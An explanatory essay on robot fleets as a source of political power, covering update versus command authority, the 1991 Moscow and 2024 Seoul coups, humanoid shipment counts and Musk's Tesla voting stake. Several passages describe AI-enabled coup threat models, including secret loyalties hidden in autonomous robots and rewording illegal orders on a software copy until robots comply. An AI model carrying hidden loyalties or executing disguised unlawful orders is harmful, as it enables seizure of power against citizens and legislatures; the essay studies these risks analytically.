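# Control of Robot Fleets as a Source of Political Power, and Whether Spreading It Makes It Safer

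## What it means to control a robot fleet

A robot fleet is a group of robots that someone can direct through one channel of command, whoever owns the individual machines. Warehouses run fleets of wheeled carriers and armies run fleets of drones, and both still need many people to support them. Several researchers who study advanced AI worry that if fleets became large and capable enough to do the work of soldiers, police officers, officials and ordinary workers, the person in command could become a de facto ruler, meaning someone who can enforce orders across a society whether or not the law gives them that right. That person might be a company's founder, a general, or a sitting president who uses the robots to escape the limits of the office.

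Other writers answer that the danger shrinks if many parties have the capability, because they would restrain one another. They usually compare this to nuclear weapons. Both sides speak of "controlling" robots, but the word covers several powers that often belong to different people.

### Owning, voting, commanding, updating

Suppose a leasing fund owns a city's 10,000 delivery robots, knee-high wheeled boxes that carry groceries along the pavement. The fund collects the rent and can sell the robots, but it has no dispatch software, and its managers may never have seen one.

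The company that built the robots has thousands of shareholders, but its founder has voting control because her special class of shares carries enough extra votes to give her a majority. She picks the board, which picks the chief executive, who decides what the company builds and on what terms it services what it has sold. Her influence is large but slow, and she exercises it through directors, managers and engineers who can argue, leak information or resign.

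Command authority is the recognised power to give the robots their orders. In this city it belongs to a delivery firm that rents the robots from the fund. Its dispatchers decide each morning which robot goes to which street. A court that wanted the robots off a street would write to this firm.

That leaves update authority, the technical power to change the software on robots already in use. A contractor in another country wrote the navigation program, and the robots install a new version only if it carries the contractor's cryptographic signature.

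On most days the fund, the founder, the delivery firm and the contractor want the same thing, so nobody notices that they are separate. Suppose the mayor, facing a large protest, persuades the delivery firm to park the robots across every bridge. The fund objects, but it can only sue or send people out to collect 10,000 robots by hand, and neither will clear a bridge by evening. The founder can call a board meeting. The contractor can, without anyone's agreement, release an update within the hour that makes the robots ignore the dispatchers or obey somebody else. In a contest that lasts minutes, update authority beats command authority, and both beat ownership. Over several years the order may well reverse, since the fund can end the lease, the founder can change contractors and a legislature can rewrite the rules for all of them.

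One party can also hold ownership, command and update authority together, as when a manufacturer rents out its own robots, runs the dispatch service and writes the software. A founder with a majority of the shareholder votes then controls all three. Update authority is the easiest of these powers to overlook, because it doesn't appear in a register of owners. An outsider might also steal it. Vermeer, Bonds and colleagues (2025) warn in *Averting a Robot Catastrophe*, a RAND Corporation paper, that millions of robots may be one software update away from serving an adversary.

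### The argument for danger

The case that a fleet could make someone a ruler has five steps.

1. Every ruler depends on other people: soldiers and police to enforce orders, officials to administer them, workers to keep the economy going.
2. Those people can refuse, and the prospect of refusal limits what a ruler dares to order.
3. Robots and other AI systems could come to do the work of all these people.
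4. A robot that works as intended obeys whoever commands it.
5. So whoever commands enough robots escapes the check that human refusal used to supply.

*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), a long paper on the political problems that very fast AI progress could bring, argues that even dictators need a coalition of supporters who administer the state and prevent uprisings, and who can desert or overthrow the leader if they become dissatisfied. It argues that a police force and army of drones and robots, built for total loyalty, would end that need. The paper cites *The Logic of Political Survival*, by Bruce Bueno de Mesquita and three co-authors, for the claim about coalitions. In their theory, a leader survives by keeping a "winning coalition" content, and the size of that coalition differs greatly between regimes. Robots could therefore be dangerous even if a ruler still needed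 some human supporters, because a ruler who must please fifty technicians is freer than one who must please an officer corps.

Someone could get such a force in several ways. Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) distinguishes singular loyalty, where a leader openly replaces staff with AI systems loyal only to that leader, from secret loyalty, where the head of an AI project hides a loyalty to themselves in systems such as autonomous military robots. In the delivery city, singular loyalty would be an open abuse of command authority, while secret loyalty would be the work of whoever writes the software. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* adds that a company at the technological frontier might build its own automated army instead of capturing an existing one.

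How far soldiers actually refuse orders is a question for historical evidence. The claim that robots could replace everyone is a forecast, and a demanding one, because it covers electricians and nurses as well as soldiers. A ruler with robot police and a human workforce would still have to fear a general strike. But robots need not replace everyone at once, and the order matters, because robot police could force striking dockers back to work, while robot dockers could not coerce anyone. It is also uncertain whether the robots would obey. If advanced AI systems turn out to have goals of their own, a fleet might obey nobody, which would be a different kind of danger and of no use to a would-be ruler.

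Some versions of the argument add the brain-computer interface (BCI), which uses electrodes on the scalp, on the surface of the brain or inside it to pick up the electrical activity of nerve cells. A computer translates that activity into an output such as the movement of a cursor, and some designs also stimulate the brain. Robots would make other people's obedience unnecessary, whereas a BCI that could detect disloyalty or change what a person wants would make it harder for people to refuse. The different meanings of control also apply to BCIs, since a patient may own an implant while its maker keeps the power to update it.

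### The reply, and the levels at which it could apply

The answer from distribution, which means dividing control among several holders, also has a simple form.

1. A fleet lets its holder rule only if nobody else can stop it.
2. If several holders have fleets of similar strength, the others can stop any one of them.
3. They have reason to, since a holder who subdued the rest of society would soon subdue them.
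4. So where enough parties hold fleets, none of them can rule alone.

*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* leans this way, recommending that data centres and the essential parts of the semiconductor supply chain be spread across democratic countries, and that the most advanced AI be kept available to many parties. But the paper also gives one reason to doubt the reply, which is that parties of similar strength may not stay that way. Take two economies on the same growth path, where size at time *t* is e^(tⁿ), and let one run ahead of the other by a fixed time *c*. The leader is then larger by a factor of e^((t+c)ⁿ − tⁿ). With ordinary exponential growth (*n* = 1) and a head start of 1, that factor stays at about 2.7. If growth itself accelerates (*n* = 2), the factor is about 20 at *t* = 1 and about 150 at *t* = 2. The paper offers this as a toy model of whole economies, but something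 like it could clearly happen with general-purpose robots that can learn most human physical tasks and build more robots when told to, so a short lead in robots might become a decisive one.

The other difficulty is what it means for rivals to "stop" each other. According to the paper, a drone swarm is currently much cheaper to build and operate than to defend against. If that holds for robot fleets generally, rivals could hurt each other without being able to protect themselves, and peace between them would depend on threats. Holders might also prefer a bargain to a fight. For example, three firms could divide a country between them, which would keep each firm in check without making the inhabitants any freer.

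The effect of spreading control therefore depends on who holds it. If each state has a fleet, governments are safer from one another, but each may still have the only fleet on its own territory. Dividing fleets among companies prevents any single firm's software from running all the machines, but a government with legal power over all the firms could still control them all. Household ownership may not spread control widely, because ten million families can each own a robot while one company keeps the power to update every one. Offices within one state can also share control, with the army, the police and the regions under separate command. States have long divided human forces this way, a practice political scientists call counterbalancing.

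Each kind of control can be concentrated or dispersed at each of these levels. For example, many people can own robots while only a few command them or control their updates.

### Robots in late 2026

Humanoids are the closest existing machines to the general-purpose robot in the argument. They have arms, hands and a roughly human torso, and move on legs or sometimes on wheels. Nobody knows exactly how many exist, but three market-research firms counted shipments for the first half of 2026. Gasgoo's *AgiBot Leads Global Humanoid Robot Shipments With Over 8,600 Units in H1* (2026) and Koetsier's *Humanoid Robot Shipments Jump 432%, China Has 95% Market Share* (2026) give IDC's figures; Counterpoint Research (2026) published its own; and the Emirati news agency WAM reported Smart Analytics Global's in *China humanoid makers hold 97% of global shipments, report says* (2026).

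| Who counted | World shipments, January–June 2026 | AgiBot (Shanghai) | Unitree (Hangzhou) | Share of Chinese makers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IDC | nearly 25,000 | over 8,600 | about 5,000 | 95% |
| Counterpoint | over 22,000 | about 9,700 | over 7,000 | at least 86% (top five makers, all Chinese) |
| Smart Analytics Global | about 19,100 | 8,400 | 5,900 | over 97% |

A Chinese trade alliance claims that Chinese makers alone shipped over 30,000 humanoid robots, according to ChinaTechNews' *Humanoid Robot Shipments Surge in China* (2026). The counts differ partly because of definitions. Unitree, which makes robots with legs, has complained for months that AgiBot's wheeled models do not belong in the category, according to *Se triplicaron los envíos de robots humanoides en un año* (2026). Definitions cannot fully explain the gap, because IDC has the highest total of the three firms but lists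 fewer robots for each of the two leading makers than Counterpoint does. Every count is more than triple that of a year earlier.

Counterpoint's later figures, in IT之家's *Counterpoint：今年 Q3 全球人形机器人出货突破 1.6 万台，服务场景成核心增长驱动力* (2026), show that over 16,000 humanoids shipped worldwide in the third quarter and over 38,000 in the year to the end of September. AgiBot had 28.8% of that quarter's shipments and Unitree 26.1%. If both companies keep update authority over what they sell, two firms under one government could rewrite the software of more than half of the humanoids shipped worldwide that quarter. China has more than 140 makers of humanoids, according to Global Times' *Humanoid robot firms including AgiBot report rapid revenue growth* (2026), but the top five took 85% of the quarter's shipments. American makers are far behind, and Figure AI and Tesla each shipped a few hundred or fewer in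 2025, according to figures from the research firm Omdia reported in Fortune (2026). Chinese customers also buy about 78% of the output, by IDC's count.

Robot fleets are limited more by what the robots can do than by their price. IDC's average price is just under $30,000, so 10,000 humanoids would cost less than $300 million, which a large company or a very rich person could pay. In Counterpoint's breakdown of the first half, 33.6% went into entertainment and shows, 27% into research and the production of training data, and about 19% into guiding and serving the public, while only 13% went into factories and 5% into warehouses. IDC likewise found about 69% going to laboratories, classrooms, stages and data centres. Smart Analytics Global seems to contradict them both, with over 70% in "industrial and commercial" use, but it may count paid performances as commercial, in which case its figure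 and Counterpoint's nearly agree.

One of the larger groups of robots under a single customer works at Chimelong's theme park in Hengqin. Gasgoo reports that more than 300 AgiBot robots have performed and led tours there since September, and that the plan is for about 1,000 by the end of the year. The best evidence of unaided work comes from factories. At Longcheer Technology's plant in Nanchang, AgiBot's wheeled G2 tests tablets along a whole inspection line at the factory's pace, checking screens, sound and radio emissions. The Shanghai government's *Humanoid robots to see 'large-scale deployment'* (2026) gives a 100 percent success rate for telling good products from bad, though it draws heavily on AgiBot's account. It also says that the first workstation took about four months to set up and later copies one to two weeks. Those times are good by production engineering standards, but a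 robot that needs a week or two of preparation for a job it already knows is not close to being able to take over whatever work a striking workforce leaves undone.

*The Top 10 Best Humanoid Robot Manufacturers in 2026* (International Business Times, 2026) reports that Figure's humanoids loaded more than 90,000 parts in 1,250 hours of work at a BMW plant in the United States. That is roughly 72 parts an hour at one narrow task. MERICS, a German institute that studies China, quotes the founder of UBTech, another leading humanoid maker, as saying that humanoids in Chinese factories are "only half as efficient as humans". A Counterpoint director told IT之家 in December that factory and warehouse projects were still at the proof-of-concept stage.

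It is harder to learn how often a person is steering the robots. Published shipment counts sort robots by maker and use, but do not separate autonomous robots from remotely controlled ones. Data production gives a partial clue, because a human operator commonly guides the robot through a task while the developer records its movements to train later models. Developers also tend to keep remote operators for tasks a robot has not learned and for rescuing it when it fails. The ratio of operators to robots probably matters more for political power than the number of robots, because operators can refuse to work. A fleet of thousands with one operator per robot depends on thousands of people, but if each operator can supervise a hundred robots, the fleet depends on only a hundredth as many.

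Forecasters expect the numbers to rise quickly. IDC's *From Task Execution to Value Creation* (2026) projected in April that shipments of humanoids would reach over 510,000 by 2030, and by the autumn IDC had raised the figure to more than 750,000. For comparison, MERICS puts China's output of industrial robots, mostly fixed machines that do a single job, at 556,000 in 2025.

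## Soldiers who refuse orders, and robots that would not

The argument that a robot fleet could make someone a ruler assumes that rulers today are held back by the chance that people will refuse their orders. The attempts to seize power in Moscow in 1991 and in Seoul in 2024 are good tests of this assumption. In both, the people giving the orders already held high office and had armed men in the right place, but they still lost.

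### Moscow and Seoul

On 19 August 1991 a committee of senior Soviet officials, including the defence minister, the interior minister and the head of the KGB, announced it had taken charge of the country. It was holding the Soviet president, Mikhail Gorbachev, at his holiday house in Crimea, and it sent tanks into Moscow. Boris Yeltsin, the elected president of the Russian republic, reached the Russian parliament building, and tens of thousands of people gathered around it. The committee planned to take the building on the night of 20 August with the KGB's Alpha Group commandos, supported by paratroopers and interior ministry troops. Alpha's officers were unwilling to attack. General Pavel Grachev, who commanded the paratroopers, was in touch with Yeltsin's side and held his men back. Three young men died that night in a clash with armoured vehicles nearby, but nobody stormed the parliament,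 and the next day the defence minister ordered the troops out of the city.

The men who held back had good reason to exaggerate their reluctance afterwards, and accounts differ over whether anyone gave a final order to attack. Soldiers also had a selfish reason to refuse, as well as a moral one, if they expected the coup to fail, and the plotters made it look weak. They failed to arrest Yeltsin and left his telephones working, and the vice-president, their acting head of state, appeared on television with trembling hands.

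South Korean President Yoon Suk Yeol declared martial law late on 3 December 2024, and a military decree banned all political activity, including that of the National Assembly. The constitution lets the Assembly end martial law by majority vote, but police closed the gates and special forces arrived by helicopter. Some members climbed the fence to get in. The special forces commander, Kwak Jong-keun, later testified that Yoon had telephoned and told him to break down the doors and drag the members out. Kwak did not do so, and Yoon denies giving the order. Colonel Cho Sung-hyun of the capital's defence command testified that he had received a similar order from his superior, and that he told reinforcements not to cross the bridge to the Assembly. Parliamentary staff behind piles of furniture sprayed fire extinguishers at the soldiers who got inside, but the soldiers did not shoot. At about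 one in the morning, all 190 members who had reached the chamber voted to end martial law, and Yoon agreed to lift it before dawn. When the Constitutional Court removed him from office the following April, it credited the quick vote to the resistance of citizens and the passive conduct of soldiers and police.

Neither army mutinied. In Seoul, a few hundred armed men did their job slowly for two and a half hours, which gave legislators enough time to vote. Working slowly takes less courage than open defiance and is harder to punish. Robots that worked as intended would not have slowed down, and they might have emptied the chamber before the vote. Yoon would still have needed generals, judges, bankers and civil servants to accept him the next morning.

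Soldiers often do obey. In 1989 Major General Xu Qinxian refused to lead his army against the protesters in Beijing, so the Chinese leadership removed him and sent the troops in under other officers. In July 1942 the commander of a German reserve police battalion in occupied Poland offered to excuse any of the older men who did not feel able to shoot the Jews of Józefów, and only about a dozen of some 500 men accepted at once. Refusal depends heavily on who the victims are. *Democracy Dies With The Rifleman* (2026), an essay on weapons and forms of government, points out that rulers have exploited this by recruiting police from a different ethnic group than the people they control. It suggests that autonomous weapons would let rulers do the same thing on a large scale.

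The best-known systematic evidence is Erica Chenoweth and Maria Stephan's *Why Civil Resistance Works* (2011), which covers 323 campaigns between 1900 and 2006 to bring down a government, expel an occupier or secede. Mainly nonviolent campaigns reached their goal 53 percent of the time, and mainly violent ones 26 percent. Campaigns did much better when the security forces defected, meaning that they stopped carrying out orders on a large scale. Part of that correlation probably arises because soldiers tend to abandon governments that are already losing. Most of the campaigns were also long struggles from below, whereas Moscow and Seoul were attempts from above that lasted days or hours. The study is therefore good evidence that refusal accompanies the fall of governments, but it cannot show how many of those governments would have survived if their troops had never refused.

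### How the worry moved to machines

The American novelist Daniel Suarez made the case to a wide audience in a 2013 talk on autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without a human deciding on each attack. He argued that such weapons would let very few people wage war, and so might return power to a few people after five centuries of movement towards democracy. He wanted the weapons banned by law.

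A supporter discussing the talk online added that American soldiers would not decide tonight to follow a tyrant, but a tyrant with an army of combat drones would not need to worry about mutiny. One sceptic thought drones might raise the chance of such a takeover only from 0.1 percent to 0.3 percent, because soldiers would mostly refuse to do things that their present commanders do not want done anyway. The supporter replied that commanders change. A trustworthy president could build the robot army and a later one could inherit it. Suppose each election carries a 5 percent chance of choosing someone who would abuse such an army. Over twelve elections, or 48 years, the chance of at least one such president is 1 − 0.95¹², or about 46 percent. With a 1 percent chance per election, it is about 11 percent. Nobody knows the right figure, but the calculation shows why the good intentions of today's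 commanders offer little long-term protection.

In an essay for Quartz, which he dates to 2013 and quotes at length in *The future of war is the future of society* (2025), the economics writer Noah Smith predicted that autonomous drones would one day be cheaper than infantry at any scale, and that the change would upend society. He asked readers to imagine a horse archer of about 1400, a nobleman who had trained for war all his life, being shot from the saddle by a farmer with a gun and two weeks' training. For centuries afterwards, infantry with guns dominated the battlefield because they were cheap and easy to train, and guerrillas with AK-47s could still defy the strongest states.

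Smith now thinks the war in Ukraine has confirmed his military prediction, though he notes that human pilots still fly the drones and that the shortage of pilots limits how many drones can fly at once. In the Quartz essay, he also argued that once robot armies became more cost-effective than human infantry, "People Power" would be obsolete, and the few could do what they wanted to the many. One reason to think so is that a government that needs many ordinary people to fight for it has to offer them something, perhaps including a vote.

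Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* starts from ordinary coups, more than 200 of which succeeded between 1950 and 2010. Some needed only a few battalions, because a small force can win if it keeps the rest of the military from intervening. Coup attempts are rare in mature democracies because soldiers there are loyal to democratic institutions and expect other soldiers to be loyal too, so an ambitious general cannot be sure anyone will follow him. Robots loyal only to him would remove that doubt, and he would need to automate only part of the army.

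In one of Forethought's scenarios, a military hurries to buy robot soldiers as tension with a rival power rises. The head of state, who is also commander-in-chief, pushes for robots that obey him. The developers train them to obey both him and the law without settling which comes first. As a result, the robots carry out some illegal orders, even though nobody set out to build an army for a tyrant. The scenario is believable partly because of how armed forces use AI now. According to Forethought, current military AI systems follow instructions, and their human operators are responsible for keeping within the law. If a robot replaces the operator, that responsibility disappears unless someone deliberately builds it into the robot.

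A ruler who came to power this way could also do without people afterwards. Strikes would achieve little against a government with AI workers. Machines could even replace the allies who had helped with the coup, so the ruler would not have to keep rewarding them as past usurpers did. A would-be ruler might also make the weapons in factories with no human employees to alert the authorities. All this requires AI that is better than the best human experts in the relevant fields, including physical work. Forethought suggests that robots may become affordable for the physical work, citing a rough estimate that a humanoid robot costs $18 an hour to run and could cost less than $1 after production grows.

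In January 2026 Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, raised the same fear in *The Adolescence of Technology*. He has in mind AI that surpasses the most capable humans and can work unaided for days or weeks. He imagines a swarm of millions or even billions of armed drones, each guided by a powerful AI and all coordinated by a stronger one (SiliconANGLE, 2026). The Decoder's *Anthropic CEO warns democracies must protect themselves from their own AI* describes his main concern about such weapons as too few "fingers on the button", so that a handful of people could run a drone army without anyone else's cooperation. He doesn't want democracies to renounce autonomous weapons, because he thinks they have legitimate uses in defence. Amodei has commercial interests here. Anthropic has a contract worth up to $200 million with the US Department of Defense, and critics such as the AI researcher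 Yann LeCun accuse the company of exaggerating dangers to win rules that would hurt its open-model competitors.

By March, Amodei was contrasting soldiers, who can question an unlawful command, with a single leader controlling 10 million drones, according to Business Today (2026). DroneXL (2026) reports that the Chinese military demonstrated one operator directing 200 fixed-wing drones that January. At that ratio, 10 million drones would need 50,000 operators, any of whom could hesitate, plus the people who charge, arm and repair the drones. Amodei's warning is about a drop from 50,000 operators to one, and nobody has yet publicly demonstrated anything close to that.

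### Whether the machines would obey

The argument assumes that a robot that works as intended obeys whoever commands it. Kyle Bogosian, who had served in a field artillery unit, disputed this assumption around 2017 in an essay against campaigns to ban autonomous weapons. He first played down the difference between soldiers and machines. In an artillery bombardment, an observer requests fire, a fire direction centre checks the coordinates for civilians and friendly troops, and the gun crew shoots. No one person stops to consider whether the killing is moral. Infantry memorise their rules of engagement, which Bogosian calls an algorithm. He then argued that a machine able to reason about military rules and its own duties well enough to replace a soldier would probably be as suspicious of strange and apparently unlawful orders as a soldier would be.

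We can't learn much about coups from the artillery example. Firing at an enemy position is routine, so soldiers don't need to deliberate before doing it. Soldiers in Moscow and Seoul hesitated when they were ordered to act against their own legislators and fellow citizens, which nothing in their routine had prepared them for.

His second point is stronger. Engineers could build robots that refuse to take part in a coup. Forethought would like them to, but it expects resistance from commanders, who may not trust a machine to overrule them when the law is unclear. It also thinks a leader with AI advisers could disguise an illegal order so that the machines accepted it. Yoon could not have known in advance what Colonel Cho would do at the bridge, but a ruler with access to the robots' software could test an order on a copy repeatedly, rewording it until the copy complied, and then give it to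 the whole fleet. If all the robots ran the same software, he would not have to worry that one might refuse when the others obeyed. Shared software would also make a well-designed refusal very powerful, since every machine would refuse at once, but only if the ruler could not change the design.

Obedience also has an advantage. Soldiers sometimes rape, torture and loot without orders, and a robot would have no motive of its own to do so. As long as a government stays lawful, an obedient machine might be safer for the people living under it than a frightened or vengeful nineteen-year-old soldier.

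### The people behind the machines

Another objection is that even if robots obeyed every order, people would still have to fuel, arm, repair, transport and program them, and those people could refuse. This challenges the premise that robots and other AI systems could do the work of everyone a ruler depends on.

According to US Air Force figures cited in the online argument over Suarez's talk, keeping a single Predator drone aloft for 24 hours took about 168 people, and the larger Global Hawk took 300, while an F-16 fighter needed fewer than 100 people per mission. Removing the pilot from the cockpit had apparently increased the number of people needed, partly because several people shared the flying and others had to study the recordings. But a Predator stays up much longer. If an F-16 mission lasts four hours, the fighter needs fewer than 25 people for each hour in the air, compared with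 seven for the Predator. A ruler who wanted constant watch over a city would care about staff per hour of flying, and by that measure the drone depended less on people than the fighter did.

These were large, remotely flown aircraft of an earlier generation, so they are a poor guide to a fleet of small autonomous drones. The labour needed to build a fleet is harder to estimate. The supporter of Suarez's argument guessed that a robot army would need as many programmers as Microsoft then had employees, and as many engineers and factory workers as Boeing had, or about 270,000 people in all. The supporter found it alarming that this was only 0.22 percent of the 120 million Americans fit for military service. A critic objected that the right comparison was with the actual armed forces, which number a few million, making the share roughly a tenth. It is hard to imagine a group a tenth the size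 of the armed forces secretly joining a plot.

People could build a robot fleet without joining a conspiracy. They could work openly for a lawful government, believing that they were defending their country, and learn what the fleet was for only after someone had turned it on the legislature. The objection that a fleet still depends on people to maintain it is much weaker against a president or general who takes over an existing fleet than against a private conspirator who has to create one.

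The critic mocked the idea that a ruler could force the mechanics to keep working, because the commander would have to threaten technicians with drones that they themselves would launch. A commander could threaten one base with another base's drones, but that would start a civil war in his own forces, and the critic saw no reason why it would go better with drones than with rifles. The reply was that coercion can grow in steps. A small loyal group could run a few drones, use them to intimidate a larger group into running more, and so on. This reply has some merit, since human tyrannies also start with a few willing enforcers, but each step has to succeed before the frightened technicians find ways to sabotage the machines.

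Most of the people who maintain robots could not act fast enough to stop a coup, though they could make it hard for the winner to stay in power. A supplier who stops sending spare parts may ground a fleet in weeks, but Yoon's attempt was over in about six hours. People who control charging, communications or updates could act in time, so a careful plotter would make sure of their cooperation first.

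The maintenance objection holds for now, because today's factory robots are nowhere near running a military supply chain by themselves. Forethought answers that AI will eventually automate the factories and the repair work too. If that happens, the objection will no longer hold, but that may be many years after robots become good enough to police a street. In the years between, a ruler would depend more on technicians than on soldiers.

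### Ruling people who do not consent

*Democracy Dies With The Rifleman* drew a different objection, which would apply even if the robots were obedient and maintained themselves. The essay had suggested that a state's ability to make weapons could stop depending on its popularity. Robot soldiers would follow orders that people would refuse, dissenters would be easy to find and destroy, and taxes on a broad workforce might matter less than control of automated infrastructure. The state could then easily ignore mass protest.

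One reader disputed the conclusion that a commander with enough robots escapes the check of human refusal, because civilians can refuse as well as soldiers. The reader argued that occupying a territory has long been harder than winning the war, since guerrillas make the territory too difficult to hold. Occupiers succeed only by convincing people that their government is legitimate, and without that legitimacy they can draw almost no power from a modern economy. The reader saw no reason why robots would be better at convincing people. On this view, civil war and mass protest work the same way, because protesters can force a government to fight an occupation of its own country.

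A second reader replied that this assumes the ruler wants something from the population. If robots dig the ore, build the goods and make more robots, the ruler needs only to guard the mines and factories. The first reader did not believe that any number of robots could guard a mine against a truly hostile population, unless the ruler was willing to kill or expel everyone nearby. Another participant noticed that the two sides now nearly agreed about how the world works, and that the main question left was whether the ruler would be willing to kill or expel those people.

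That exception weakens the legitimacy objection considerably. A human army can carry out mass killing only if thousands of people are willing to take part. Rulers have found such people before, but they also had to organise them and keep them at it. With robots, one willing person would be enough. The need for legitimacy therefore protects the population only from a ruler who has some scruples, or who needs the people alive and in place.

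It also gives too little weight to rule by fear, which lies between consent and massacre. People have often obeyed governments they considered illegitimate because they were afraid. The political scientist Peter Liberman, in *Does Conquest Pay?* (1996), found that ruthless conquerors could extract a great deal from modern industrial societies. One of his main cases was the German occupation of western Europe. Robots could make rule by fear easier. Guerrillas usually win by killing soldiers until the occupier's public tires of the war, but destroying robots would leave no families grieving. Guerrillas also depend on their neighbours' silence, which protects them less if cameras and software can work out who met whom. However, sabotage may do more damage as more of the economy runs on machines. *Democracy Dies With The Rifleman* itself predicts that individual hackers and saboteurs will still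 be able to disrupt large systems, although one reader thought that defences run by a far superior AI would shut them out.

The defender of legitimacy wrote, without citing a source, that governments that shoot protesters and end up fighting an occupation lose between 5 and 20 percent of the time. Even if that is right, they win at least 80 percent of the time, which might encourage a determined autocrat. Robots would presumably improve the government's odds.

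Another reader argued that occupation no longer matters much, because recent wars aim to destroy an enemy's factories, missiles and air defences rather than govern its people. That may be true of wars between states, but someone who can only destroy things from a distance is not a de facto ruler. One country could keep another permanently disarmed, and so have a veto over it, but the disarmed country could still run its own schools, courts and police, and its people might still be able to vote.

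Even a ruler who never needs consent might not last. One contributor to the exchange expected extreme centralisation to decay because subordinates flatter the leader, talented people leave, the leader has to delegate to deputies who may turn disloyal, and eventually someone has to succeed him. Forethought thinks AI could remove these limits too, because a ruler could set AI systems to preserve and pursue his aims far into the future. But those systems would have to stay loyal for generations without supervision, which is much more than a coup requires, so a robot-backed regime could be hard to maintain even if it was easy to establish.

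### Whether the rifle brought democracy

Suarez's history, in which mass armies helped to spread power and robots would take it back, has critics. One reader of *Democracy Dies With The Rifleman* observed that longbows, pikes and gunpowder were challenging mounted knights from about 1200 and had convincingly beaten them by about 1500, and asked, "So then where was the democracy?" In most of Europe it took another three or four centuries to arrive. Smith's account of the gunpowder age has the same problem. Armies grew from tens of thousands of men to hundreds of thousands only in the 1600s, and the states that won were those best at collecting taxes and borrowing money. He cites the sociologist Charles Tilly's argument that these wars produced the modern bureaucratic state, which is not the same as a democracy. In the twentieth century, fascist and communist governments also raised enormous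 armies, with the help of ideology and radio.

A possible reply is that soldiers' political power depended on whether they could bargain, and not on their numbers alone. Another reader argued that democracy appears when the best fighting force is a large class of people with enough training, money and education to organise and make demands, rather than a mass of interchangeable peasants. Athens fits fairly well, since its heavy infantry were also its voters. Its navy depended on skilled rowers from the middle and lower classes, which may be why those classes had political power too. But only about 10 to 20 percent of Athens's residents were citizens, so even there soldiers won power for themselves and not for everyone.

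Under this version of the history, robots would not necessarily end democracy. The reader who proposed it thought the outcome would depend on whether the decisive fighters were young middle-class engineers with small drones or AI executives with multibillion-dollar models. The engineers would be numerous and hard to replace, so states would have to keep them happy. If the executives were decisive, they might number in the tens or hundreds, with some thousands of exceptionally skilled staff, and the rest of the population would have little to bargain with.

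The refusal argument depends only on the narrower claim that some rulers fail because the people they send disobey orders. Seoul is an example of this, regardless of how gunpowder affected the right to vote.

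## Tesla's Optimus and Elon Musk's demand for influence

Soldiers can stop a president by refusing his orders, but in a company, the directors and the shareholders who elect them are best placed to stop the chief executive. Elon Musk runs the American car maker Tesla, which is developing a humanoid robot called Optimus. He has said publicly that he wants more protection against removal before he builds Optimus in large numbers, and in October 2025 he called those robots an army.

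### The request for a quarter of the votes

In January 2024 Musk wrote on X, his social network, that he was uncomfortable making Tesla a leader in AI and robotics without about 25% of the shareholder votes. Otherwise, he would rather build such products outside the company. *Elon Musk wants more control of Tesla* (Gerut, 2025) quotes his reason for choosing that figure: "Enough to be influential, but not so much that I can't be overturned." By July 2025 he owned about 13%, and he told analysts that activist shareholders, who buy stakes to force changes on a company, might easily push him out. He still wanted "not so much control that I can't be thrown out if I go crazy".

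On Tesla's earnings call of 22 October 2025, a shareholder asked about the difficulties of bringing Optimus to market. Musk ended his answer by asking whether he could "just be ousted at some point in the future" if he built "this enormous robot army". He said the pay award that shareholders were then considering was really about this worry, because he did not intend to spend the money. Electrek's *Elon Musk says he needs $1 trillion to control Tesla's robot army* quotes him as wanting "Not control but a strong influence" over the robots. At the end of the call he interrupted his finance chief to return to the subject. Bloomberg Law's *Musk Hijacks Tesla Earnings Call to Vouch for His Pay Plan* (2025) reports that he again said shareholders should be able to fire him if he went insane.

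On the call, Musk mainly criticized ISS and Glass Lewis, two firms that advise investment funds how to vote, and called the firms "corporate terrorists". Index funds own a large part of Tesla, and he said that so many of them follow this advice that the two firms in effect control the company.

Electrek, whose article is openly hostile to Musk, noticed that he switched mid-answer from "I" to "we" and from "control" to "strong influence", and took the first versions as his true opinion. Unscripted speech is weak evidence for that, and "army" may have meant only a very large number of machines, as in "an army of cleaners". The article's other criticism is harder to answer. It argues that anyone who commands an army should be removable, and that each citizen who votes on the matter normally has one vote, whereas Musk wanted a quarter of the votes on whether he stayed.

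### The pay award and the larger stake

The award has 12 parts, each worth 1% of the company, according to the investor presentation in Tesla's *Schedule 14A* (2025). To earn a part, Musk must raise Tesla's market value to a set level, from $2 trillion for the first part to $8.5 trillion for the last, and meet an operational target. Eight of these targets are for profits. The other four are 20 million vehicles delivered, 10 million subscriptions to Tesla's driving software, 1 million robotaxis in service and 1 million robots delivered. Musk can vote the shares in a part once he earns it, but he must stay at Tesla for years before he gets their economic value. The last two parts also require him to develop a framework for choosing his successor.

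If Tesla delivered a million robots and reached the required market value, Musk would gain 1% of the votes. The award ties his power over the company only loosely to the size of the fleet, since he could earn the other 11% without selling any Optimus robots.

On 6 November 2025 shareholders approved the award with over 75% of the votes cast, according to the pay consultancy Meridian (2025), although both advisory firms had opposed it. Musk, who then had about 413 million shares, may have cast some of those votes himself. Shareholders cast about 2.45 billion votes on another proposal that day. If turnout on the award was the same and he voted all his shares for it, about 70% of the other votes were in favour. The advisers evidently have less power over Tesla's shareholders than Musk fears.

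Musk has since gained more than half of the extra votes he wanted, without the new award. A Delaware judge cancelled his 2018 award in 2024, but the state's Supreme Court restored it in December 2025. IT之家's *马斯克行权特斯拉2018年薪酬方案 账面收益高达1160亿美元* (2026) reports that Musk exercised the award's options in June 2026 and received about 286 million shares, after Tesla withheld some to cover the exercise price. He cannot sell the shares before January 2028.

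By October 2026 Musk had 19.8% of Tesla, according to Mint's *Tesla sets December vote on Elon Musk's CEO role* (2026), and had earned none of the 12 parts of the 2025 award. Until he earns them, Tesla's corporate secretary votes the award's 424 million shares in the same proportions as other shareholders vote theirs, so they cannot change the result of a vote. The 19.8% seems to leave these shares out of Tesla's total, because Musk's own shares, about 700 million, would be only 17.7% of the 3.95 billion votes that Tesla Mag's *Assemblée générale de Tesla* (2026) counts.

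### What it would take to remove him

In a simple model, a single yes-or-no vote decides whether Musk is removed. If a fraction *T* of all shares vote, and Musk votes his fraction *m* for himself, his opponents need more than (*T*/2)/(*T* − *m*) of the other votes. If 80% of shares vote and Musk holds 13% of the company, he loses when about 60% of the other votes go against him (40/67 ≈ 0.597). If he holds 25%, removing him takes about 73%.

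| Musk's share of all votes | Share of the other votes needed for a simple majority | Share needed for two-thirds of all shares |
|---|---|---|
| 13% (2025) | 60% | over 99% |
| 19.8% (late 2026) | 66% | impossible |
| 25% (his stated wish) | 73% | impossible |
| 29% (if he earns the whole award) | 78% | impossible |
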